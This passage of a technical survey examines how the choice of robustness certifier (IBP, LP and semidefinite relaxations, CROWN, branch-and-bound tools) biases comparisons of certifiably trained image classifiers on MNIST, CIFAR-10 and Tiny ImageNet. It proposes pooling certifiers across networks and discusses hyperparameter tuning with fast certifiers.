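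PGD-NN is an extreme case of a foreign network. The LP relaxation certified it on none of the images, although its true error is at most 18%, so it is at least about as robust as LP-NN. This does not show that adversarial training is the better method, because the architectures differ. PGD-NN has three hidden layers, of 200, 100 and 50 units, while the other two networks have one. Its entry for the gradient bound is missing because that bound applies only to networks with a single hidden layer.

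With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a figure of 20% is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the large differences in the table. A more serious limitation is that the table has only one network for each method. The two networks tie under the semidefinite relaxation, but retraining either one with other settings might change that.

The shared certifier was also slow. It took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the LP, so 1,000 images would take more than 17 days. An exact solver might not have been a better choice. Raghunathan and colleagues report that one developed at the same time could only bound Grad-NN's error at 30%, presumably because it ran out of time on some images.

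Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, repeated part of the experiment on Grad-NN and LP-NN. The LP certified 82% of images on LP-NN and 42% on Grad-NN, while the semidefinite relaxation certified 88% on both. PGD caused errors on 12% of images for LP-NN and 10% for Grad-NN. LP-NN's true robust accuracy on their images is therefore 88%, and Grad-NN's is between 88% and 90%, so LP-NN's 40-point advantage under the LP is entirely bias.

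The LP certified only 3% of images on Grad-NN in the 2018 experiment, but 42% in the other. The choice of test images could hardly produce such a difference, and Maleki and Adibi do not explain it, so the size of the LP's bias against Grad-NN is uncertain. Both experiments do show a bias in that direction, and a tie under the semidefinite relaxation.

### A loose certifier can win when each method uses its own

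Results from Jovanović and colleagues show how using each method's own certifier can systematically favor one method, even though every method gets the bound it was designed for. When they certified whole test sets with all five of their relaxations, a network's own relaxation almost always gave the best result or came within 0.1 points of it.

Two of their convolutional networks, evaluated at ε = 0.3, illustrate the problem. One was trained with IBP and the other with DeepZ, a linear relaxation that places two parallel lines around each unstable ReLU. DeepZ is much tighter than IBP on ordinary networks. The table gives certified accuracy, with attack accuracy in the last row. (The original table appears to have the headings for DeepZ and CROWN exchanged. The figures here follow the assignment that agrees with the paper's main results.)

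| | IBP-trained (%) | DeepZ-trained (%) | Lead of the IBP-trained network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8 | 0.4 | 86.4 |
| DeepZ | 12.4 | 69.8 | −57.4 |
| CROWN | 46.7 | 74.0 | −27.3 |
| Own certifier | 86.8 | 69.8 | 17.0 |
| PGD attack | 89.7 | 87.0 | 2.7 |

When each network is certified with the relaxation used to train it, the IBP-trained network leads by 17.0 points. Its true lead is at most 15.7 points, because it is robust on at most 89.7% of images and the DeepZ-trained network on at least 74.0%. The IBP-trained network could even be slightly behind, because it may be robust on as few as 86.8% of images and the DeepZ-trained network on as many as 87.0%.

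IBP training gains here, even though IBP is the looser certifier, because training can make IBP almost exact. On the network trained with it, IBP understates robust accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. DeepZ understates the robust accuracy of its own network by at least 4.2 points, since CROWN certifies that many more, and possibly by as many as 17.2.

This affects how to interpret the finding that training with tighter relaxations leads to lower certified accuracy, which Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. The finding holds for certified accuracy, as they state it, but the figures for these two networks do not show that IBP training produced much more real robustness. The IBP result is also the best of ten random seeds, which averaged 86.1%.

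### Six training methods under three certifiers

Raghunathan and colleagues' networks are small and old. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues made a similar comparison with modern methods, using six networks of the same seven-layer architecture, all trained on CIFAR-10 for ε = 2/255. They certified the test images with IBP, CROWN-IBP, and MN-BaB, running MN-BaB only on images that the two faster certifiers had failed to certify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column here is the attack accuracy minus the MN-BaB figure, which is the largest that the share of robust but uncertified images can be.

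| Training method | IBP (%) | CROWN-IBP (%) | MN-BaB (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Largest possible MN-BaB gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 0.11 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 0.17 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 1.35 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 1.95 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 1.88 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 3.28 |

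Of the six networks, IBP certification ranks the IBP-trained network first and the MTL-IBP network last, while MN-BaB ranks all six in the opposite order. The MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy rises from 0.62% under IBP to 64.41% under MN-BaB with the same weights, while the IBP-trained network gains less than 2 percentage points.

When the networks are certified with CROWN-IBP, the one trained with CROWN-IBP ranks first, but its lead of 0.29 points is too small to mean much. The change in each network's score between certifiers is better evidence that a network benefits from being certified with the method used to train it. Certifying with CROWN-IBP instead of IBP adds 4.94 points for the network trained with CROWN-IBP and 0.35 for the one trained with IBP. However, it adds far more for the networks trained with the four newer methods, because IBP's bounds on them are so loose.

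All four newer methods use IBP in their training loss, but IBP is clearly still not a good certifier for the finished networks. Judging each network by its own training certifier therefore doesn't work for such methods. A reader who saw only the IBP column would conclude that MTL-IBP training had failed.

The attack figures show which network is more robust in 12 of the 15 pairs. The IBP-trained network is the least robust of the six, because its attack accuracy is lower than the MN-BaB figure of every other network. By the same reasoning, the CROWN-IBP network is the second least robust and the TAPS network the third. The ranges for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP all overlap with one another, so the order of these three is unknown.

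Even MN-BaB may bias the comparison toward networks that are easy to certify. Under MN-BaB, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.42 points, while the true lead is between 8.31 and 11.70 points. The comparison may therefore understate MTL-IBP's lead by up to 3.28 points, but it can overstate it by at most 0.11. This bias is small compared with that of the IBP certifier, which has a gap of at least 63.79 points on the MTL-IBP network and at most 1.88 on the IBP-trained one.

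The choice of branch-and-bound tool seems to matter little. Mao and colleagues also compared MN-BaB with OVAL at this ε. Of the 10,000 test images, both tools certified 6,436, neither certified 3,549, and only one certified the remaining 15. Still, those 15 images amount to 0.15 percentage points, which is close to the 0.20-point gap between STAPS and MTL-IBP.

Six networks are enough to prove that a ranking can reverse, but not to establish how often it happens. The exact reversal is also partly luck, because it depends on near-ties at both ends, with STAPS and MTL-IBP only 0.10 points apart under IBP certification. When Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, the average MN-BaB figures were 63.62% for SABR, 63.96% for STAPS and 64.00% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.37. Another seed could easily change the order of these three, but it would not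 bring IBP training, which averaged 55.32%, up to their level.

The IBP column also doesn't show how well the newer methods could do if IBP were the only certifier available. Mao and colleagues tried IBP weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for MTL-IBP at this ε. Someone limited to IBP certification would choose a much larger weight, and at a weight of 1 the MTL-IBP loss is the IBP loss. The table therefore compares six particular networks, not everything the six methods can produce.

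However, the broad order under a strong certifier does not depend on these particular settings. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP over a wide range of settings and certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP produced all the networks that no other network matched or beat in both ordinary and certified accuracy.

The order depends on ε. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that all four methods contributed networks to this group. In *CTBENCH*, the MN-BaB figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255 are within 0.13 points of one another. *CTBENCH* gives no figures at this ε for IBP or CROWN-IBP as certifiers, so it doesn't show whether a similar reversal occurs. Any reversal would probably be weaker, because training at large ε makes IBP's bounds much tighter on all the networks.

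### When the certifier is being tested

The comparisons so far have used a certifier to evaluate networks. Papers that propose a new certifier instead use networks to show how tight the certifier is, and the choice of networks can make it look tighter than it is.

On a single network this comparison has no bias. The true robust accuracy is the same for both certifiers, so it cancels:

certified by P − certified by Q = gap of Q − gap of P

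The difference between two certifiers' results on a network therefore equals the difference between their gaps on that network. It is a mistake to assume that the result holds for other networks. The semidefinite relaxation, which takes five times as long as the LP relaxation, certifies 77 points more than the LP on Grad-NN but only 2 points more on LP-NN. Someone who tested the LP only on LP-NN would find that it misses at most 4 points of robustness and might conclude that it is nearly exact.

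Both kinds of error can occur together when a paper introduces a training method along with its certifier and evaluates each only with the other. A high certified accuracy is still valid for that network, but it does not show that the certifier would work on anyone else's network or that rival networks are less robust. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) uses the term "co-training" for a certifier's dependence on the training method and describes it as a general property of relaxation-based certifiers.

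The semidefinite relaxation is evidence against such a general claim. It certified at least 80% of images on each of Raghunathan and colleagues' three networks, and it did better than the LP on LP-NN. But all three networks were small and fully connected, and on PGD-NN the relaxation's gap could still be as large as 9 points.

Testing a certifier on a network trained with a different one can still make it look better than it is if the two certifiers are closely related. On the IBP-trained convolutional network from Jovanović and colleagues, hBox, which is never looser than IBP, certified 86.8% of images, within 3 points of the attack accuracy. On their CROWN-trained network, it certified 0.3%, against an attack accuracy of 84.3%. A fair test of a certifier therefore needs networks from several unrelated training methods, including some that used no certifier.

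Even then, the attack accuracy gives only an upper bound on the gap, and a weak attack makes a certifier look looser than it is. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoid this problem by constructing test cases whose robustness is known in advance from mathematical analysis, so any robust case that a certifier fails to prove is a definite miss. They tested five leading certifiers this way and found that different cases were hard for different parts of the certifiers, such as the relaxation or the search. A certifier's score on constructed cases, like its score on trained networks, therefore depends on which cases the evaluator includes.

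## How to certify every network under the same rules

Cross-certifier evaluation certifies each network with certifiers other than its training certifier and applies the same rules to all networks. An evaluator can carry it out in six steps:

1. Fix the networks, the test inputs, ε, the certifiers and their settings, the hardware, and the time limit per input.
2. Count every input that a network misclassifies as not robust, and set it aside.
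3. Run a strong attack on the remaining inputs, and set aside those on which it finds an error. No sound certifier could certify them, so trying would waste time.
4. Run the cheapest certifier on what is left, then the next cheapest on the inputs that the first failed to certify, and so on up to the most expensive.
5. Count an input as certified if any of the certifiers proves it robust.
6. For each network, report the interval from certified accuracy to attack accuracy. Its width is the unresolved share, meaning the inputs that the certifiers could not prove and the attack could not break.

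For example, in the *CTBENCH* figures of Mao and colleagues for their MTL-IBP network at ε = 2/255, 6,441 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are certified, 3,231 are not robust (including 2,118 misclassified without any perturbation), and 328 are unresolved.

Using the same inputs for every network matters because some images are hard for all of them. Mao and colleagues certified 4,311 of the 10,000 images on all six of their networks at this ε, and 2,350 on none. If the networks had failed independently, these counts would have been about 507 and 35. If an evaluator drew separate test images for each network, one network could get an easier set by chance. With a common set, the 6,661 images with the same result on every network cancel out of every comparison.

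Differences in settings and hardware are easier to overlook. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, apart from the batch size. Careful tuning is known to improve its results, but they reasoned that tuned settings might suit one training method or architecture better than another. Both they and Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, but Kaulen and colleagues could do much more computation in that time because they used Nvidia H100 processors, whereas Mao and colleagues used the much slower L4 at ε = 2/255.

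The pool of certifiers should include every certifier used to train any of the networks. Each network can then benefit from all the certifiers, including the one that may suit it best.

Choosing the attack requires similar care, because a network can also become specialised to an attack. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* describes "catastrophic overfitting", which can occur when adversarial training uses a single-step attack. The network remains robust to that attack, but its accuracy under PGD, which takes many steps, falls to about 0%. An evaluator who used only the training attack would report an attack accuracy that is far too high. The interval would still contain the true robust accuracy but be too wide to be useful.

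### Why certificates can be pooled

Let R be the set of test inputs on which a network is truly robust, and let S₁, …, Sₜ be the sets that t sound certifiers certify. Then

each Sᵢ ⊆ R, so S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ ⊆ R

each Sᵢ ⊆ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ, so |S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₜ| ≥ max |Sᵢ|

The first line proves that pooling is sound, and the second proves that it certifies at least as many inputs as the best single certifier. The first result depends on every certifier in the pool being sound, because one faulty certifier can add false certificates to the union.

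Pooling two certifiers helps when each can prove something the other cannot, which is true of many pairs. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that the LP relaxation is tighter than their semidefinite relaxation on a single ReLU but looser on several ReLUs that share inputs. Two small examples confirm this.

The first is the earlier two-input example, with the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The LP lets h₁ + h₂ reach 3, so its bound is −0.5. The semidefinite relaxation lets the sum reach only 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so its bound is about 0.09, which is enough for a certificate.

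The second example has the margin 0.8 + 0.75x − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 3]. The worst case is 0.05, at both ends of the range. The LP's upper line for the ReLU is 0.75(x + 1), which gives exactly 0.05. The semidefinite relaxation replaces this line with a curve:

ReLU(x) ≤ ½(x + √(2x + 3))

The curve meets the line at both ends and lies above it in between. At x = 0.5, the curve allows the ReLU to output up to 1.25, while the line allows only 1.125. The semidefinite bound on the margin is therefore −0.075, so this time only the LP succeeds. An evaluator who runs both certifiers can certify both cases.

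### Cascading Robustness Verification

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues propose an algorithm for pooling certifiers, Cascading Robustness Verification (CRV). They designed it to correct two weaknesses of relying on a single incomplete certifier. The first is that the certifier may be loose. The second, which they call "training and verification misalignment", is that a network's certified accuracy can drop simply because the evaluation uses a different certifier from the training. The second weakness is a special case of the first, since the certifier fails because it is loose on a network trained with a different one.

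The algorithm takes a list of certifiers in order of cost. For each input, it runs the first certifier, stops if that gives a proof, and otherwise moves to the next. The order is the same for every input. The main theorem is the union result above, together with a formula for the cost. With two certifiers that take average times T₁ and T₂ per input, and with p₁ as the share of inputs that the first one certifies,

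average time per input = T₁ + (1 − p₁) T₂

This is less than T₂, the time needed to run only the second certifier, when T₁ < p₁T₂. Even a fast first stage therefore saves time only if it certifies enough inputs.

Maleki and colleagues tested the cascade on Grad-NN and LP-NN, the two MNIST networks from the 2018 experiment, with the LP first and the semidefinite relaxation second. Their most striking result was for Grad-NN at ε = 0.25, where the cascade certified 36% of the inputs, compared with 22% for the semidefinite relaxation alone. The cascade also cut the average time per input from 156 minutes to 72.

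Most of the time saving comes from removing constraints in the semidefinite program that barely tighten the bound, not from pooling. The LP certified 14% of the inputs, so if its own running time is negligible, the formula gives 0.86 × 156 = 134 minutes, which matches the paper's time for the plain cascade. The variant that also removes constraints took 72 minutes. Another variant, which starts with a loose semidefinite program and adds constraints in stages, took 177 minutes. This was longer than the semidefinite relaxation alone because the loosest stage certified nothing at this ε.

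The 22% looks inconsistent with earlier results for what appears to be the same network. At ε = 0.1, the semidefinite relaxation certified 80% of images in the 2018 experiment and 88% in Maleki and colleagues' experiment. That difference could be chance. Maleki and colleagues do not state how many images they used, but their certified accuracies are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 images. With that many images, the sampling error would be about 5 or 6 points.

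The fall to 22% is mainly due to the larger ε. PGD caused errors on 10% of the inputs at ε = 0.1 and on 58% at ε = 0.25, so at most 42% of the inputs can be robust at the larger value. (The paper's introduction gives this limit as 48%.) This leaves a gap of up to 20 points between the inputs that are robust and those certified, and at least 14 of those points are inputs that the LP certified and the semidefinite relaxation missed. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge on some inputs and so gave no certificate. Looseness on single ReLUs may also have contributed, but they do not report how many failures had each cause.

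Since 14 + 22 = 36, the two certifiers certified none of the same inputs. This is surprising, because inputs that are easy for one to certify are usually easy for the other. At ε = 0.2, the semidefinite relaxation certified most of the inputs that the LP did (12 of the 14 percentage points).

The method in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) avoids solver failures of this kind. It solves the dual of the semidefinite program, in which each constraint gets a non-negative multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the margin, and the solver improves the choice step by step, so the last bound is still valid if time runs out. The solver's memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while that of the usual solvers grows with the fourth power.

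### When a shared certifier is too weak

The full results from Maleki and colleagues are more informative than the headline figure because they cover both networks at four values of ε. The fifth column gives the share of inputs that at least one of the two certifiers proved robust.

| ε | Network | LP (%) | Semidefinite (%) | Either (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Grad-NN | 42 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
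| 0.10 | LP-NN | 82 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.15 | Grad-NN | 14 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.15 | LP-NN | 80 | 84 | 84 | 88 |
| 0.20 | Grad-NN | 14 | 66 | 68 | 72 |
| 0.20 | LP-NN | 78 | 66 | 82 | 84 |
| 0.25 | Grad-NN | 14 | 22 | 36 | 42 |
| 0.25 | LP-NN | 78 | 22 | 78 | 78 |

Neither network was trained against this semidefinite relaxation, but it is too weak at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 to show a large difference between them. The two networks tie under it at every ε, while the intervals show that LP-NN is at least 10 points more robust at ε = 0.2 and at least 36 points more robust at ε = 0.25. The LP greatly exaggerates LP-NN's advantage at ε = 0.1, but it detects a real advantage at ε = 0.25.

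In the semidefinite column, the paper lists the same average running time for both networks at each ε, to a hundredth of a minute. Two different networks are unlikely to have identical times, so the figures for one may have been reused for the other. The tie at ε = 0.1 is therefore weaker evidence than the tie in the 2018 experiment. The conclusions about the two larger values of ε do not depend on this column, because the LP alone certifies 78% of inputs on LP-NN at both, which is above Grad-NN's attack accuracy.

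Pooling certifiers makes a network's result depend less on any one of them, but the network still needs at least one certifier in the pool that is tight on it. Maleki and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they call their cascade "model-agnostic", meaning that its certification performance does not depend on how a network was trained. At ε = 0.25, the cascade resolves every input on LP-NN but leaves 6% unresolved on Grad-NN.

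### Comparing intervals

If network A has higher certified accuracy than network B, its true lead can be smaller than its certified lead by at most B's unresolved share and larger by at most A's.

In the *CTBENCH* results at ε = 2/255, the IBP-trained network clearly ranks below the MTL-IBP network because its interval (55.99% to 56.10%) is entirely below the other (64.41% to 67.69%). The ranking of SABR (63.61% to 65.56%) and STAPS (64.21% to 66.09%) is unclear because their intervals overlap.

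| Comparison | Lead in certified accuracy (points) | Smallest possible true lead (points) | Largest possible true lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP over IBP | 8.42 | 8.31 | 11.70 |
| MTL-IBP over SABR | 0.80 | −1.15 | 4.08 |
| STAPS over SABR | 0.60 | −1.35 | 2.48 |
| MTL-IBP over STAPS | 0.20 | −1.68 | 3.48 |

The intervals don't support ranking the three methods in the last three rows, but a paper that reported only certified accuracy could present those rows as a ranking.

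At ε = 8/255, the intervals leave even more of the ranking undecided. The CROWN-IBP network is clearly the least robust of the six, at 32.59% to 32.77%. The intervals of the other five all contain the range from 35.41% to 35.48%, so those networks could be equally robust. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Mao and colleagues used ε = 1/255 and got much clearer results. The intervals do not meet in 14 of the 15 pairs of networks. In the remaining pair, the STAPS interval begins at 22.31%, where the CROWN-IBP interval ends, so the STAPS network is at least as robust.

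These conclusions are about particular trained networks, and retraining could change those based on close results. Over three random seeds on Tiny ImageNet, STAPS averaged 22.03% certified accuracy and CROWN-IBP averaged 21.69%, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.42 points. The intervals rank the two trained networks, but the difference between the methods is within the variation from training.

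### Whether a complete certifier is neutral

A complete certifier would be neutral if it had unlimited time. Under a time limit, networks that take longer to certify lose more inputs.

Certified accuracy is least informative for adversarially trained networks. In *CTBENCH*, the interval for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network runs from about 0% to 72.41%. It contains the intervals of all six certifiably trained networks, so the PGD-trained network could be more robust than any of them or less robust than all of them. The lower end is also imprecise because it rests on only ten images. If the certifier could prove robustness on 20% of images, there would still be about an 11% chance that it proved none in a sample of ten.

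Among certifiably trained networks, the differences in certification time are smaller but still considerable. The table gives the average time per test image on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The first column of times is Mao and colleagues' total for each network divided by 10,000. The second is from Kaulen and colleagues, who averaged over 10 or 11 networks for each method. Since the hardware and certifiers differ, only times within the same column can be meaningfully compared.

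| Training method | Mao and colleagues (seconds) | Kaulen and colleagues (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 13 | 7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 19 | 27 |
| TAPS | 11 | not tested |
| SABR | 16 | 52 |
| STAPS | 30 | not tested |
| MTL-IBP | 27 | 47 |

In the second column, SABR networks take seven times as long to certify as IBP-trained ones. This fits the earlier explanation that IBP training leaves fewer unstable neurons for branch and bound to split. The pattern is weaker in the first column, where TAPS is the fastest and SABR is close to IBP, but MTL-IBP and STAPS still take more than twice as long as IBP. At ε = 8/255, the pattern disappears. Kaulen and colleagues' averages for their four methods range from 9 to 16 seconds, and the IBP-trained networks are the second slowest.

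Longer certification times do not necessarily change a ranking. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, most of the networks that offered each training method's best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy stayed the same. At ε = 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 hours to 227 for SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get a similar result, which roughly halved the total time.

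The certified accuracies themselves did rise as the time limit increased, so a figure from a 100-second run is not comparable with one from a 1,000-second run. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for finding the best networks and long ones for the final results in a paper. They used 300 seconds in their own MNIST experiments and note that their certified accuracies might have been higher with the 1,000 seconds that earlier papers allowed.

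Their test also covers only networks that used IBP in training. Those networks are all fairly easy to certify, which is probably why a shorter limit rarely changed their order. The result does not show that 100 seconds is enough to compare them with adversarially trained networks, for which even 1,000 seconds is far too short. Adversarially trained networks also differ from one another. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that the IBP loss on CIFAR-10 falls as the training attack takes more steps, so stronger attacks tend to produce networks with tighter bounds.

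Larger networks can also take longer to certify. When Kaulen and colleagues compared architectures with a limit of 300 seconds, five-layer MTL-IBP networks took an average of 9 seconds per image and wide seven-layer ones took 14. They warn that the short limit may have favoured the smaller networks and that the wide ones might do better with more time.

A time limit therefore favours small networks and networks with few unstable neurons. At small ε, it usually favours IBP and CROWN-IBP training over SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP, and it favours all of these over adversarial training. The possible bias among certifiably trained networks is modest. In the *CTBENCH* results at ε = 2/255, it is at most 3.28 points, the largest unresolved share among these networks. The corresponding limit for the PGD-trained network is about 72 points.

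### When two certifiers agree

Running a second complete certifier may not rule out bias, because both certifiers can fail on the same images. MN-BaB and OVAL gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and only 9 at ε = 8/255, where both certified 3,537 images and neither certified 6,454. If their failures had been independent, they would have differed on more than 4,500 images at each ε.

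Much of the agreement between the certifiers was unavoidable, so independence is the wrong standard for judging it. Mao and colleagues do not name the network they used, but of the six networks at each ε, only the one trained with MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy that fits the counts. At ε = 2/255, that network is not robust on 3,231 images, so any sound certifier must fail on them. Either tool can certify most of the other images.

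The 328 images that MN-BaB left unresolved are a better test. MN-BaB and the faster certifiers run before it certified 6,441 images, and both tools certified 6,436, so OVAL must have certified 10 images that MN-BaB did not. Adding a second complete certifier therefore resolved about 3% of the unresolved images and would have raised the certified accuracy from 64.41% to 64.51%. At ε = 8/255, by the same calculation, OVAL certified 5 of the 61 images that MN-BaB left unresolved. Mao and colleagues decided that such a small gain did not justify the much longer running time and used only MN-BaB for their main results.

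They attribute the agreement to shared principles, since both tools use branch and bound. If a network has many unstable neurons or loose relaxations, both tools run out of time on much the same images. The agreement is good evidence that neither result depends on implementation details, but weak evidence that the results are neutral between training methods, because both tools would share any bias against networks that are hard to split and bound.

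A certifier from another family can resolve many more inputs. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.25, the LP certified 14 of the 20 points that the semidefinite relaxation had left unresolved, although solver failures had inflated that share. Dathathri and colleagues obtained even larger gains on adversarially trained convolutional networks. Their semidefinite solver certified 88% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1, compared with 1% for LP relaxations, and 40% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, compared with 6%. The networks on which MN-BaB failed in *CTBENCH* were different, and the solver might do less well on them. But the results show that adversarial training need not make a network impossible to certify, and that using certifiers from only one family can leave such a network with a much wider interval than necessary.

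## Tuning and selecting models with a certifier

A certifier can influence a published result before the final evaluation. Certified training has many hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the weight on the IBP loss), and developers usually train many networks with different settings and publish the best. They may also choose between checkpoints, copies of one network saved at different points in training, or between runs that differ only in their random seed. Choosing by certified accuracy requires a certifier, and because branch and bound is slow, developers often use a faster one.

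### Choosing with one certifier and reporting with another

Suppose a developer picks the candidate with the highest certified accuracy under a weak certifier, then certifies only that candidate with a strong one. Write W(c) and S(c) for the certified accuracy of candidate c under the weak and the strong certifier. Let ĉ be the chosen candidate and c* the one with the highest S. The choice costs S(c*) − S(ĉ) points. Because W(ĉ) is at least W(c*),

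S(c*) − S(ĉ) ≤ [ S(c*) − W(c*) ] − [ S(ĉ) − W(ĉ) ]

The right-hand side is the number of points the strong certifier adds on the best candidate, minus the number it adds on the chosen one. If it adds the same number on every candidate, choosing with the weak certifier loses no certified accuracy, however weak that certifier is. The loss can be large only if the weak certifier misses much more robustness on the best candidate than on the chosen one.

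The strong certifier can't prove robustness that the chosen network lacks. Mao and colleagues trained networks with IBP and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A developer who compared the two using IBP as the certifier would keep the IBP-trained network, even though its certified accuracy under MN-BaB is 8.42 points lower. Even a perfect certifier could recover only 0.11 of those points, because MN-BaB already proves nearly all the robustness that the IBP-trained network has.

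Choosing a checkpoint raises the same problem. Mao and colleagues found that some methods, including MTL-IBP, have no usable metric for choosing between checkpoints, so for those methods they averaged the weights from different points in training.

### The mixing coefficient in MTL-IBP

De Palma and colleagues argue that the best value of α, the weight on the IBP loss, depends on the certifier used to evaluate the network, and that less precise certifiers need a larger α. They also tested two related losses, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP. CC-IBP mixes the margin found by the attack with IBP's lower bound on the margin before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the adversarial and IBP losses.

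They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of α values and certified the first 1,000 test images with IBP alone, with the better of IBP and CROWN, and with branch and bound. Ordinary accuracy fell steadily as α rose. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy under IBP generally rose with α, so tuning with IBP would select a value near the top of the range. Under the tighter certifiers, certified accuracy could rise and then fall. For MTL-IBP at this ε, the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and branch-and-bound certified accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01, far below the value IBP would select.

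At ε = 8/255, the best trade-offs under branch and bound came at about α = 0.5, and the choice of certifier mattered much less. The table gives certified accuracy for the MTL-IBP networks that De Palma and colleagues selected for their main results. ImageNet64 is a set of small photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and ε | α | IBP (%) | Better of IBP and CROWN (%) | Branch and bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
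| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 96.67 | 97.17 | 98.38 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 10.87 | 12.13 |

IBP certifies nothing on the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255, so a developer who tuned with IBP would have discarded it. CROWN certifies far more, but a developer who tuned with it could still choose the wrong setting. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the published IBP and MTL-IBP settings for this ε in a single code base. CROWN certified 53.21% of images on the IBP-trained network and 50.09% on the MTL-IBP network, so a developer who compared only these two settings with CROWN would wrongly choose the IBP one. IBP training corresponds roughly to α = 1, and some value of α between the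 two settings might have scored higher than either under CROWN.

The computation needed for certification can also restrict the search directly. On ImageNet64, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05 to limit computation. They point out that this favoured Exp-IBP, whose loss is never larger than that of MTL-IBP at the same α. Exp-IBP reached 13.30%, against 12.13% for MTL-IBP and 11.87% for CC-IBP. They suspect that smaller coefficients would have given better trade-offs, so part of Exp-IBP's lead may come from the speed of the certifier.

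### A search over two accuracies

A developer who tunes a network must also decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues note that the *CTBENCH* networks were tuned for certified accuracy alone and De Palma and colleagues' networks for the sum of certified and ordinary accuracy, while most papers do not state their objective. Kaulen and colleagues argue for comparing methods by their Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front contains each of its networks for which no other network from that method is higher on one accuracy without being lower on the other.

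The search tunes IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP separately, varying 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. It starts with 10 random combinations of settings, trains a network with each, and measures both accuracies. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the two accuracies from the settings, and uses these predictions to pick the combination expected to improve the front most. After each new network, it updates the model and repeats. Each run has 100 trials, and three runs with different seeds give 300 trials per method on each benchmark.

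The search measures certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, in that order, and runs each slower certifier only on inputs that the faster ones left undecided. Branch and bound would have been far too slow. Certifying 300 networks would take about four and a half years on one processor at the speed it later reached on the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

After the search, Kaulen and colleagues merge the fronts from the three runs. If more than five networks remain, they group those with nearly identical results and pick one at random from each group. They certify the selected networks with α,β-CROWN in its default configuration and build the final front from these results.

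Keeping the whole front, rather than only the network with the highest certified accuracy under CROWN, gives some protection against a weak tuning certifier. A network trained with a small α may have low certified accuracy under CROWN but enough ordinary accuracy to stay on the front and reach the final certification.

The protection is incomplete, because the search still discards a network if another beats it on both ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy under the fast certifiers, even when branch and bound would give the discarded network the higher certified accuracy. The search also required at least 40% certified accuracy from the fast certifiers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* reached only 23.31% under CROWN-IBP. Full CROWN would probably certify more, but perhaps not enough to reach 40%.

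In practice, the search led to small values of α. The three MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 have α between 0.001 and 0.002, below the 0.004 that De Palma and colleagues chose. The values are not directly comparable, because the search also changed the training radius and the attack. But 0.001 was the smallest value in the search range, so smaller ones might have done better.

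### How well the cheap certifiers predicted the final order

Kaulen and colleagues compared the order of the networks under CROWN and α,β-CROWN using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if reversed, and around 0 if unrelated. The number of networks is in brackets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
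| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
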